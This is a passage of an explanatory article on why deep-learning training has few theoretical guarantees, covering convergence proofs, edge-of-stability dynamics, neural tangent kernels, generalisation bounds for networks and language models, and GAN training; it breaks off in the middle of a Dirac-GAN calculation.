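# Why deep-learning training has few theoretical guarantees, and how practice relies on tips and tricks

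## What would a theoretical guarantee for training a neural network promise?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Each layer of the network multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds further numbers called biases, and passes the result through a simple fixed curve, the activation function. During training, a computer starts with random parameter values and changes them little by little until the network's outputs match a collection of examples. Deep learning means using networks with many layers, and most current systems for recognising images or writing text depend on it.

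A theoretical guarantee is a proof that, under stated assumptions, training or the trained network will behave in a stated way. For simple models, guarantees cover the whole process. Deep networks often train well too, but mathematicians can explain only part of why. The few guarantees for them tend to cover either an idealised network or a weaker outcome than an engineer would want. Where guarantees are missing, engineers rely on tricks, which are training choices they adopted because they worked in experiments.

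### Parameters, loss and gradient descent

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) divides a deep-learning system into four ingredients. The architecture is the layout of the layers, and the data are the examples. The task is a formula that scores the network on those examples. This score is called the loss, and lower is better. The learning rule is the procedure for changing the parameters.

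A simple example is a network with two layers, one weight in each and no activation function, so that an input x produces the output w₂·w₁·x. If the only training example is input 1 with correct output 1, and the loss is squared error, training means making (w₁w₂ − 1)² small. Any two weights whose product is 1 make the loss zero.

The standard learning rule is gradient descent. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one slope per parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent takes a step the other way:

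new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the length of each step. It is a hyperparameter, a value chosen by a person or an automated search rather than learned during training. In practice, the computer estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent.

The aim of training is a low loss on new data. Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, distinguishes the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the training examples, from the expected risk, which is the average loss over everything the same source of data might produce. Nobody has all that data, so engineers estimate the expected risk by measuring the loss on test examples held back from training. The difference between performance on the training data and on new data is the generalisation gap,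 and a network generalises if this gap is small.

### Five different things to prove

"Guaranteed to work" could mean at least five things.

The weakest guarantee is that some setting of the parameters solves the problem. Universal approximation theorems, for example, establish that a network with enough units can match any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the classical versions do not specify how fast the error falls as the network grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) presents a sharper existence result, Telgarsky's theorem about a zigzag function. A deep network computes this function exactly by reusing one small module, while much shallower networks miss it by a fixed margin even with exponentially many units. Zhao cautions that the theorem does not prove that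 training will find the compact deep version.

Local convergence means that training that starts close enough to a solution moves to that solution and stays there. How close it must start depends on the solution and the learning rate. In the toy network with a learning rate of 0.1, training that starts near w₁ = w₂ = 1 settles on a nearby pair with product 1. The pair w₁ = 10, w₂ = 0.1 fits equally well, but the loss curves so steeply there that each step overshoots, and a small error in the product becomes about nineteen times larger at the next step.

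Global convergence removes the condition on the starting point, so training reaches a solution from any ordinary one. A good theorem of this kind also gives a rate, so that one can work out in advance how many steps suffice. The existence of a solution is a much weaker guarantee. If the toy network has ten layers and every weight starts at 0.1, a perfect solution still exists (all weights equal to 1), but the slopes at the start are about two billionths. Gradient descent at the same learning rate would need about sixty million steps to move away from the starting region. Wider networks can fail more abruptly. *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025) describes badly initialised networks that are "dead on arrival", with the same output for every input.

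A generalisation guarantee concerns how closely a network's performance on new data matches its performance on the training data. It neither implies nor follows from a guarantee of convergence, which concerns the search for parameters. A program that stores every training example in a lookup table has zero training loss but is useless on new inputs. A network that gives the same output for every input may generalise almost perfectly, in the sense that it performs about equally badly on training data and new data.

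The last kind of guarantee is a certificate, a proof about one trained network, often about one input, that holds however the network was trained. Even excellent generalisation does not guarantee correct behaviour on a particular input, because generalisation concerns average performance. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from the finding that changes to an image too small for a person to notice can make an accurate classifier give the wrong answer. A certificate for one network is also no evidence that the next training run will succeed.

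Jiao and colleagues put several of these pieces into one inequality. Compare the trained network's expected loss with the lowest that any predictor could reach. The excess is at most the sum of three errors:

excess loss ≤ approximation error + statistical error + optimisation error

Approximation error is the error that even the best network of the chosen design would make. Statistical error comes from having a finite sample. Optimisation error is the gap in training loss between the network that training produced and the best one available. Bounding the total error requires bounding all three, but many analyses set the optimisation error to zero. They prove results about a network that minimises the training loss exactly, and leave open whether any algorithm finds it.

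### A guarantee that works

For some problems, the optimisation error is fully under control. The theorem requires the loss to be convex and to have smoothness L. Convex means that a straight line between any two points on the loss's graph never passes below the graph, so the surface is a bowl with no separate valleys. Smoothness L means that when the parameters move by some distance, the gradient changes by at most L times that distance, so L limits the curvature.

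If a minimum exists and the learning rate is 1/L, then after T steps of gradient descent

loss − minimum loss ≤ L × (initial distance)² / (2T)

where the initial distance runs from the starting parameters to a minimiser. With L = 10, an initial distance of 1 and T = 500, the right-hand side is 10/1000 = 0.01. Ten times the accuracy costs ten times the steps.

The proof in Garrigos and Gower's *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) bounds the sum of the excess losses over the run. Smoothness ensures that a step of this length never raises the loss. Convexity ensures that the downhill direction also leads towards the minimiser. Together they show that each step cuts the squared distance to the minimiser by at least 2/L times the excess loss remaining after the step. The squared distance cannot fall below zero, so the excess losses add up to at most L/2 times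 the initial squared distance. Because the loss never rises, the last of the T excess losses is the smallest, so it is at most 1/T of their sum.

These two assumptions are enough to guarantee the bound every time, and its formula does not include the number of parameters. The bound covers the worst case, and the actual result may be far better. For the loss 5θ², where L is 10, a learning rate of 1/L reaches the minimum in one step. But the condition on the learning rate matters. If gradient descent starts at θ = 1 on the same loss with a learning rate of 0.2, it jumps between 1 and −1 forever. With any larger learning rate, it diverges.

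Even here the guarantee is about training loss alone. Generalisation would need a separate proof.

### Which assumptions a deep network breaks

More or less all of them. The toy network, small as it is, already breaks the two main ones.

The loss surface is not convex. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give zero loss, so on a convex surface the point halfway between them, (0, 0), would too, but its loss is 1. The gradient there is also zero, so gradient descent that starts at (0, 0) never moves. In a convex problem, a zero gradient guarantees that the loss is at its minimum, but it doesn't here.

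The loss also has no smoothness constant. Its curvature in the direction of w₁ is 2w₂², which is 200 when w₂ is 10 and 20,000 when w₂ is 100. No constant L bounds the curvature everywhere, so there is no safe learning rate of 1/L to choose. Mu and Klabjan (2026), in *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness*, consider this a more critical obstacle than the lack of convexity.

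Other assumptions fail less visibly. The theorem assumes that a minimum exists at a finite distance, but with common classification losses, a network that already classifies every training example correctly can often keep lowering its loss indefinitely by making its weights larger. Many networks use an activation function with a sharp corner, so the gradient is not defined everywhere. *Generalized Convexity and Smoothness via Conjugate Duality* (2026) lists differentiability, convexity and smoothness among the assumptions that deep networks routinely violate. Smoothness is not assured even along the path that training takes. According to *Optimizer Dynamics at the Edge of Stability with Differential Privacy* (2025), learning rates used in practice frequently bring the sharpness, the largest curvature at the current parameters, close to or beyond the limit that the classical guarantees allow.

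The proof no longer applies, but that doesn't show that training will fail. The guarantees that can replace it are weaker. Mu and Klabjan proved one for feedforward networks (those in which data pass straight from input to output) of any width and depth and from any starting point, provided that the activation functions are smooth and the learning rate is small enough for the current weights and loss. Under these conditions, the smallest squared gradient reached in T steps shrinks towards zero at a rate of 1/T^(1/k) for a network of k layers. Taken literally, this rate means that a tenfold reduction takes a thousand times as many steps with three layers and ten billion times as many with ten. A small gradient also doesn't guarantee a small loss, as the point (0, 0) in the toy network shows.

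### Two problems with an opponent

In a min-max problem, one set of parameters is chosen to lower a quantity and another set is chosen to raise it. Two well-known training methods have this form.

The generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a method for producing new samples that resemble a set of data, such as photographs of faces. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced it with two networks. The generator G turns random noise z into a sample G(z). The discriminator D takes a sample and outputs a probability that it came from the real data. The objective is

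min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where E stands for an average, over real samples x in the first term and over noise in the second. The expression is large when D gives real samples a high probability and generated ones a low probability. Training changes D to raise it and G to lower it.

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that an ideal solution exists if the generator G and the discriminator D can be any functions. In that solution, G reproduces the data distribution exactly and D outputs ½ everywhere. They also proved that training converges if both have enough capacity, D reaches its optimum at every step, and the updates act directly on G's distribution. Their experiments met neither of the last two conditions, because they updated D only once for each update of G, to save computation, and they updated weights rather than the distribution. Updating weights causes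 the same problem here as in the toy network, where (w₁w₂ − 1)² is convex in the product w₁w₂ but not in the weights themselves. Goodfellow later conceded in his *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) that results which depend on convexity do not apply to deep networks. In the original paper, he and his colleagues had already defended using such networks by citing their excellent performance "despite their lack of theoretical guarantees".

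Adversarial training has a different purpose, which is to make a classifier withstand deliberately altered inputs. Mądry and colleagues write its objective as

min over θ: E[ max over δ in S: loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters, x for an input and y for its correct label. S is the set of alterations δ that an attacker may make, such as changing each pixel by at most a fixed amount. The inner maximisation searches for the most damaging alteration of each input, and the outer minimisation adjusts the classifier to cope with it. The opponent is therefore a new search that the computer runs on every input, rather than a second network as in a GAN.

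This objective has an advantage over the GAN objective, because a small worst-case loss on an input means, by definition, that no permitted alteration of that input will produce a wrong answer. But the worst-case loss is hard to find. The inner problem is not concave (the upside-down counterpart of convex), so a gradient-based search may stop at a local peak and miss a higher one. The loss it finds is only a lower bound on the true worst case, so a low value from a weak search does not prove that the worst case is low.

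The term "adversarial training" has two meanings, which can confuse newcomers. In the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), the heading "Adversarial Training" introduces GANs, whereas Mądry and colleagues use the term for a method of training classifiers. Here, "adversarial training" always means the classifier method, and "adversarially trained networks" includes both GANs and those classifiers.

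Practitioners mostly train networks without any of these guarantees. Simon and colleagues are theorists who argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is on its way, but they wrote in 2026 that the field's methods still come largely from trial and error and that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning".

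## How much can be proved about training a single network?

Without an opponent, training is an ordinary minimisation problem. The classical guarantee fails for deep networks, partly because engineers often use learning rates that are too large for the curvature of the loss, but training usually works anyway.

### The edge of stability

Take a loss with one parameter x, equal to ½Sx². Its curvature is S everywhere and its slope at x is Sx, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

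new x = x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x

Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηS. Training converges if this factor is between −1 and 1, which requires S to be below 2/η. With η = 0.1, the threshold is 20. A curvature of 15 gives a factor of −0.5, so x changes sign at every step but halves in size. A curvature of 25 gives a factor of −1.5, so after ten steps the distance is almost 58 times as large as at the start, and the loss, which is proportional to the square of the distance, is more than 3,300 times as large.

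With many parameters, the loss curves by different amounts in different directions. On a quadratic loss, even one direction with curvature above 2/η, where η is the learning rate, makes training diverge. Theorists therefore track the largest curvature, called the sharpness. A quadratic approximates a deep network's loss near any point, so one would expect successful training to stay where the sharpness is below 2/η.

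In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported that gradient descent on ordinary networks typically reaches the threshold and then hovers around it, a regime they named the edge of stability. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) follows one such run closely. The network is a Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. It is trained on part of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The learning rate is 0.01, so the threshold is 200.

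The sharpness climbs from the start and reaches 200 at about step 2,900. The weights then swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, further each time, as the quadratic calculation predicts, and the loss starts to rise. But the sharpness then drops below 200 and the swings die down, whereas the calculation predicts that they would keep growing until training failed. The sharpness slowly rises again and the cycle repeats. For the rest of the run the sharpness stays near 200, and the loss falls overall, with many short rises. Cohen and colleagues used all the training examples at every step, so the randomness of small batches cannot be the cause of this behavior.

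Not every training run reaches the edge of stability. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained small networks on CIFAR-10 with ten optimisers (variants of gradient descent) and learning rates from one ten-millionth up to about 1. The sharpness followed the 2/η pattern, with a correction for each optimiser, only at the high rates. At the low rates it fell below its initial value, and the choice of optimiser hardly mattered once Lee and Lee had allowed for the effective step size. But the loss in these low-rate runs stayed near its initial value even after 200,000 steps. A learning rate can therefore be small enough to satisfy the classical theory, but an engineer would not want to use one that trains so slowly.

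### Why training does not diverge

The explanation came in 2023, when Damian and colleagues looked one order beyond the quadratic approximation. Cohen and colleagues give a short version of the argument. Let w̄ be the centre of the oscillation, u the sharpest direction and x the current displacement along it. The gradient at the displaced point is

∇L(w̄) + xS·u + ½x²·∇S(w̄) + smaller terms

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and ∇S the gradient of the sharpness. The first term is the ordinary gradient at the centre. The second changes sign with x and produces the swings. The third contains x², so it has the same sign on both sides of the valley. A step against the gradient is therefore also, in part, a step towards lower sharpness, and this part gets stronger as the swings get wider. The oscillation acts as its own brake.

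A loss with two parameters is enough to see the brake at work. It is a simplified form of an example from Berthier (2026), *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*:

loss = ½yx² − εy

This is a valley with its floor at x = 0. The loss falls gently as y grows, but the walls also get steeper, because the sharpness on the valley floor is y itself. Gradient descent gives

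new x = (1 − ηy)x
new y = y + η(ε − ½x²)

Suppose η = 0.3 and ε = 0.01. While x is tiny, y rises by about 0.003 per step until it passes the threshold of 2/0.3 ≈ 6.67. Then x starts to grow in magnitude. Once x² exceeds 0.02 (|x| above about 0.14), the bracket in the second line turns negative and y falls again. The sharpness ends up hovering around 6.67, and neither x nor y diverges.

The example also fails if x is exactly zero, because x then stays zero, the brake never engages and y increases forever. Berthier's own version adds two terms, one to nudge x away from zero and one to damp the cycles, because the simplified loss does not fully reproduce the behavior of real networks.

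### Central flows

Predicting every swing is hard because several directions usually reach the threshold together. Their swings then affect each other, and the motion is often chaotic. Cohen and colleagues therefore took on the easier problem of predicting the path the weights follow on average. They describe this path with a smooth curve called the central flow. For one oscillating direction, the derivation has three steps.

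The first step is to average the gradient over the oscillation. The displacement x is positive as often as negative, so the term with x cancels, but the term with x² does not. The average gradient is therefore ∇L + ½σ²∇S, where σ² is the average of x².

Next, find σ². In experiments the sharpness stops rising at 2/η, so Cohen and colleagues require it to stay constant along the averaged path. Only one value of σ² achieves this:

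σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖²

The term in angle brackets measures how fast ordinary descent would raise the sharpness, and ‖∇S‖ is the length of the sharpness gradient. In the valley example, ordinary descent raises y at a rate proportional to ε and ‖∇S‖ is 1, so σ² = 2ε = 0.02, the same balance point as before.

Finally, put this value back into the averaged update:

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

The result is gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps), except that at the threshold it leaves out the part of each step that would change the sharpness. Below the threshold, σ² is zero and the result is ordinary gradient flow. When several directions are at the threshold, a matrix replaces σ².

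A downhill step with one component removed still goes downhill, or at worst stays level, so the loss never rises along the central flow. This explains how training can make steady progress overall while the loss jumps up and down from step to step. But the loss may not reach its minimum, because the flow can stop wherever the whole gradient lies in the removed direction.

The central flow predicts training very well. In the Vision Transformer run it stayed close to the actual weights over thousands of steps, while gradient flow drifted away, and it also predicted the size of the swings. Cohen and colleagues found similar accuracy on other architectures. But they describe their derivation as informal, and they tested the flow only on training that uses all the examples at every step. Nobody knows why the sharpness rises in the first place, or why gradient flow is such a good approximation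 below the threshold. The proved limits on the distance between gradient flow and actual training grow exponentially with time, so they don't explain why the two stay so close.

Three papers from 2026 put the idea on firmer ground. The weakest point of the original derivation is that it assumes what one would like to explain, namely that the sharpness stays at 2/η. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, drops this assumption and writes separate equations for the centre of the oscillation, its direction and its size x. The equation for the size is

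dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x

so the swings grow above the threshold and shrink below it. Their effect on the centre does the rest, and the sharpness settles at 2/η without anyone requiring it to. The model also reproduces the loss spikes at the moment when training first reaches the edge, which the central flow averages away. Marion does not claim that the derivation applies to every loss. It fails for a quadratic one, where the sharpness is constant and there is nothing for the brake to act on.

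Berthier argues that the central flow becomes exact for a loss made of a steep valley plus ε times a gentle slope, as ε shrinks to zero. The motion then has three speeds: the weights swing at every step, the braking cycle takes on the order of 1/√ε steps, and the drift along the valley takes on the order of 1/ε steps. With ε = 0.0001, these are roughly 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. The central flow describes the drift. Berthier calls the results conjectures with strong supporting evidence, because the method matches terms of equal size without bounding the terms it leaves out. It also assumes that the path stays where the sharpness is at most 2/η.

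Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, derive the central flow and a competing model from a single formula for two successive positions w and w′ of the weights:

L(w) + L(w′) − ‖w − w′‖² / (2η)

The slope of this expression is zero exactly when gradient descent is standing still or jumping back and forth between w and w′. A steady swing therefore counts as a resting state under this formula, but not under the loss alone. Regis and Chewi use the formula to derive central flows for optimisers with momentum, which keep a running average of past gradients. These include Adam, which engineers use far more often than plain gradient descent.

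This is probably the most accurate theory of how real networks train, but it doesn't guarantee that training will succeed. Damian and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, gradient descent at the edge of stability follows the constrained path, but no one has proved that the path of an ordinary deep network ends at a low loss.

### What the proofs for very wide networks show

Global convergence does have a proof for one kind of network, the very wide kind. The proof follows the network's outputs instead of its parameters. Let eᵢ be the error on training example i. Under gradient flow with squared error (and time in suitable units),

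rate of change of eᵢ = − sum over j of K(i, j)·eⱼ

K(i, j) is a sum over all the network's parameters. Each parameter contributes the slope of the output on example i with respect to that parameter, multiplied by the same slope for example j. The table of these values for every pair of examples is the neural tangent kernel. Each entry measures how far correcting the output on example j also moves the output on example i.

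The equation is exact, and *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) derives it in three lines. The lectures also explain that the equation looks hopeless to work with because K depends on every parameter of the network, is random since the starting weights are random, and changes throughout training.

If K were constant, the difficulty would disappear. The errors would split into independent patterns, each shrinking as e^(−λt), where the rate λ is an eigenvalue of K (*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, 2026). A pattern with λ = 0.01 would take a hundred times as long to learn as one with λ = 1, but as long as every λ was above zero, the training loss would go to zero whatever the initial errors.

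K stays almost constant during training if the network is wide. The toy network with output w₂·w₁·x had one hidden unit. With m hidden units and the output scaled down to match, the output is (1/√m) times the sum of aⱼwⱼx. For the single training input x = 1, K is the average of aⱼ² + wⱼ², which is about 2 if the weights start as random numbers of typical size 1. To move the output by 1, each weight needs to change by about 1/(2√m). With 10,000 hidden units, that is 0.005, and K changes by roughly one part in ten thousand. With one hidden unit and both weights starting at 0.1, K rises from 0.02 to 2 by the time the network fits the example.

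Zhao calls the structure of the full proof a bootstrap. The first step is to assume that K stays nearly constant. Under that assumption, the errors shrink at a known rate, and the weights move only a short distance before the errors are gone. In a wide enough network, such a small movement cannot change K by much, which justifies the assumption. Theorists impose this regime by making the network much wider than it is deep and starting the weights at a scale of 1/√width, as *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) describes.

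Theorists call this regime "lazy", which hints at the objection to it. If K never changes, the hidden layers supply a fixed set of features (quantities the network computes from its input), and training only adjusts how the network combines them. Zhao compares this with a model whose hidden layer is random and frozen. The wide network has a richer set of features, but they are also fixed. The *Pre-Strings Lectures* conclude that this "cannot be the crux of deep learning", because nothing inside the network affects the course of training in this regime.

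The edge of stability gives a separate reason to think that practice lies outside the lazy regime. A model whose output is linear in its parameters has a quadratic loss under squared error, so its sharpness never changes. If the learning rate were above the stability threshold, the sharpness could not fall to restore stability, and training would diverge. When Cohen and colleagues trained a Vision Transformer with squared error, its sharpness rose steadily and training did not diverge.

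The claim that infinitely wide lazy networks learn no features depends partly on how features are defined. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) defines them through the statistical correlations between data points, and shows that features in this sense do change during training. This definition does not extend the convergence proof to networks of ordinary width, for which the available results are weaker, such as Mu and Klabjan's guarantee of a small gradient.

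### Why classical generalisation theory fails

Suppose a network has zero error on its training examples. The classical way to show that it will also do well on new data is uniform convergence. This means proving that, given enough examples, every function that training might return has a training error close to its expected error on new data. The number of examples needed depends on how flexible this class of functions is. Standard measures of flexibility, such as the VC dimension, grow with the number of parameters.

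In 2017 Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed that this suits deep networks badly. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, they replaced the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones and trained standard image classifiers on them. The networks still reached zero training error. Because the random labels were unrelated to the images, the error rate on new images was about 90%, the same as guessing among ten classes. With the true labels, the same architectures generalised well.

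A uniform generalisation bound for every network such an architecture can represent must cover the one that memorised random labels. That network has a generalisation gap of about 90 percentage points, so the bound must be at least that large for every network in the class, including those that generalise well. An inability to memorise therefore cannot explain why those networks generalise.

Shrinking the class to the networks that training actually produces from properly labelled data does not always fix the problem. *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) gives cases where it fails. In the main example, each input has a short signal that reveals the label, followed by a long stretch of random noise. A linear classifier trained by gradient descent picks up the signal, but it also memorises the noise in its training examples.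 The memorised noise is irrelevant on a new input, because long stretches of random noise hardly resemble one another, so the signal determines the answer, which is almost always right.

If we reverse the sign of every number in the training set's noise and leave the signals and labels alone, the memorised noise counts against the correct answer and outweighs the signal, so the classifier gets every example wrong. The altered set is just as typical as the original, because the noise is equally likely to have either sign. So for a typical set of examples, training could have produced a classifier with a true error near 0% but an error of 100% on that set. A uniform bound has to cover this combination of classifier and examples, which makes it vacuous. Nagarajan and Kolter proved this for the linear classifier and found the same effect experimentally in a network with one hidden layer.

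The argument is limited because, in the troublesome combination of network and sample, the error on the sample is far above the true error. A bound that only restricts how far the true error can exceed the training error does not have to cover that case. Such a bound can also allow a larger gap for some networks than for others.

### Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds

Compression bounds are of this kind. They start from a simple case. Suppose that someone fixes a network before seeing any data. With n examples, the probability that its training error comes out more than ε below its true error is at most e^(−2nε²). Training chooses the network after seeing the data, so the proof has to cover every network it might have chosen. It does so by dividing a total permitted failure probability δ among them. A network that one can write down in b bits receives a share of 2^(−b)·δ. Provided that no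 description is the beginning of another, the shares add up to no more than δ. Solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √[(b·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

The formula uses the length of the shortest known description of the trained network, not the number of parameters.

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training examples. A network with one million 32-bit parameters has a description of 32 million bits. With δ = 0.05, the square root is then about 13.6, so the theorem guarantees only that the true error is below the training error plus 1,360%, which is vacuous. If the same network can be compressed to 10,000 bits, the square root drops to about 0.24, and a training error of 2% guarantees a true error of at most about 26%. The square root falls below 1 only when the description is shorter than about 173,000 bits, or a sixth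 of a bit per parameter. For it to fall to 0.01, the whole network would have to fit into 13 bits.

PAC-Bayes bounds (the name combines "probably approximately correct" with Bayes) replace the single network with a probability distribution over networks. Before seeing the data, one chooses a distribution P, and training then produces another distribution, Q. In the version that Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) use in *Bound to Disagree*, with probability at least 1 − δ,

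average true error ≤ average training error + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)]

The averages are over networks drawn from Q, and KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q has moved from P. If Q puts all its probability on one network to which P gave probability 2^(−b), then KL(Q‖P) is b·ln 2, and the bound is almost the same as the compression bound. If many nearby weight settings work about equally well, Q can spread over them instead of specifying one exactly, which makes KL(Q‖P) smaller. In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy used this idea to compute non-vacuous bounds for neural networks with many more parameters than training examples.

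Neither bound applies directly to the network that an engineer trained and wants to use. The compression bound covers the compressed network, and the PAC-Bayes bound covers a randomised one, whose weights are drawn afresh from Q.

### Reaching the original network

Bazinet and colleagues bridge this gap with a second measurement. They train a stand-in that has a good compression or PAC-Bayes bound. Then they run the stand-in and the original network on examples that neither has trained on, and count how often their answers differ. These examples need no labels. Whenever the original is wrong, either the stand-in is wrong too or the two disagree, so

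true error of original ≤ true error of stand-in + true rate of disagreement

and each term on the right has a proved upper limit. They applied this to a small network on MNIST and to ResNet18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10. All the bounds in the table hold with 99% probability.

| Data and stand-in | Stand-in: test error | Stand-in: bound | Original: test error | Original: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
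| MNIST, compressed | 0.89% | 2.45% | 0.50% | 3.45% |
| MNIST, randomised | 0.82% | 2.28% | 0.50% | 4.83% |
| CIFAR-10, compressed | 14.95% | 20.15% | 5.84% | 35.06% |
| CIFAR-10, randomised | 11.33% | 14.04% | 5.84% | 28.13% |

These guarantees apply to unmodified networks. An older type of bound, based on the size of the weights, gave about 4 × 10²¹% for the same ResNet18. But 28% is still a loose bound for a network with a 6% error rate.

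The compressed stand-ins' descriptions are short partly because they cover only the later part of training. Bazinet and colleagues first trained the stand-ins on part of the data, a fifth for MNIST and half for CIFAR-10, and the bound counts only what changed afterwards. They report that on CIFAR-10 these changes improved the stand-in only marginally, if at all. Most of the guarantee therefore comes from testing an almost finished network on data it had not seen. Their tightest result for CIFAR-10, 17.36%, came from a stand-in trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest.

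The bolder claim in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) does not hold up. Than and Phan report bounds, without using a stand-in, for 30 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They divide the space of inputs into 200 regions, count the training examples in each, and calculate an allowance from the counts.

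In their simplest version, the allowance is 36.65 percentage points for all 30 networks, because the formula uses nothing about a network except its training error. A network that has memorised random labels has a training error of zero, so the formula puts its true error at no more than 36.65%. But with 1,000 random classes the true error is 99.9%, so the theorem cannot be correct as stated. Bazinet and colleagues tested the method without raising this objection and found it almost useless on smaller problems. On CIFAR-10, it gave an error bound of about 91%, while guessing gives an error of 90%.

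### Bounds for language models

Language models have billions of parameters, so compression has to be extreme. Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous bounds of this type in 2024, for models including GPT-2 and LLaMA2. Than and Phan point out that those bounds cover compressed and fine-tuned versions of the models, and that the compression sometimes made the models much worse.

Bazinet and colleagues tried their disagreement method on GPT-2, which they had trained to tell positive from negative product reviews. They used a loss that cannot exceed 0.18. GPT-2 had a test loss of 0.010, and the bound was 0.152. The bound was much tighter for DistilBERT, a language model about half the size, which had a test loss of 0.012 and a bound of 0.059. Both bounds apply to the original models.

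In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) also leave the model unchanged. They insert a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The bound grows with the number of dictionary features in use, about ten thousand, instead of with the billions of weights. The loss is the average number of bits needed to encode the next token (a word or piece of a word).

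Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal obtain a guaranteed upper bound of 14.84 bits per token on the loss of the smallest GPT-2, compared with 15.62 for blind guessing. For Google's Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for blind guessing. The GPT-2 bound means that the model does at least as well as someone guessing evenly among about 29,000 of its 50,000 tokens. This is technically non-vacuous, but any user of GPT-2 can see that it does far better. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal concede that an ordinary bound from held-out test data would be tighter, but they prefer theirs because it links generalisation to the model's internal structure.

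Another way to keep the description short is to fix the weights and learn only the prompt, the instruction given to the model. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, searched automatically for a prompt that would make Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash recognise hate speech. The prior P is itself a language model, so a prompt that reads naturally has a short description. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" had the best bound, 46.8% at 90% confidence, and a test error of 11.2%. A much longer prompt, found by optimising accuracy alone, had a test error of 14.1% and a vacuous bound of 163%. The guarantee covers the chosen prompt with that fixed model, so it does not explain how the model's weights came to generalise.

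The tightest results come from a case where training changes a model only slightly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code, and training makes the successful kinds of answer more likely. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) treats the model before this training as fixed, so the description has to cover only the update and not the billions of original weights.

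Even so, an ordinary update is too long. Zhu and colleagues first train a "teacher" in the normal way, by adding a moderately sized set of trainable weights to Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. They then train a "student" to imitate the teacher, using only a handful of trainable numbers to control the student's whole update. Finally, they round each of these numbers to one of five levels. The theorem holds however the student was found, so the teacher's much larger update adds nothing to the bound.

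A further complication is that a language model picks its words at random, so the same prompt can earn a reward on one attempt and not on the next. Zhu and colleagues handle this by drawing all the random numbers in advance. The prompt and the update then determine the answer, so the standard argument applies. They sampled 64 answers per prompt, which made the error from this randomness negligible.

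They tested the method on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, using about 440,000 to 2.5 million training problems in each area. In all four, the guaranteed accuracy, at 95% confidence, was within 6 to 11 percentage points of the student's measured accuracy. It was also 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy, which proves that the student learned something that carries over to new problems. When they replaced the special compression with a standard small update, the bounds for the same model were vacuous.

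The guarantee applies only to the rounded student, which keeps just 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. The teacher, which a company would normally deploy, has no bound. The theorem also requires that the original model be independent of the training problems, which is hard to verify when the problems are public and the model was trained on web text. It covers new problems only if they come from the same source as the old ones. Zhu and colleagues add that no one has shown that such severe compression works for models much larger than four billion parameters, which include most of the models people use.

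## Why can two networks trained against each other fail to settle?

Gradient descent on a single network lowers one loss, at least on average. In a GAN, the generator's updates lower the objective and the discriminator's updates raise it, so there is no single loss that both networks lower. Training can therefore cycle without settling, even when both networks are tiny and follow their exact gradients.

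### A GAN with two parameters

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) introduces the Dirac-GAN, an example small enough to solve by hand. The data consist of a single point, 0. The generator also produces a single point, θ, whatever noise it receives. The discriminator is a straight line with slope ψ, so it gives a point x the score ψx. Here a high score means "generated" and a low score means "real".

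With a linear loss, the simplest choice, the objective is θψ. Training changes θ to lower the objective and ψ to raise it. The only solution is θ = ψ = 0, where the generator reproduces the data and the discriminator gives every point the same score.

The slope of θψ is ψ in the direction of θ, and θ in the direction of ψ. With learning rate h, one step of training is therefore

new θ = θ − hψ
new ψ = ψ + hθ

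The squared distance from the solution after this step is

(θ − hψ)² + (ψ + hθ)² = (1 + h²)(θ² + ψ²)

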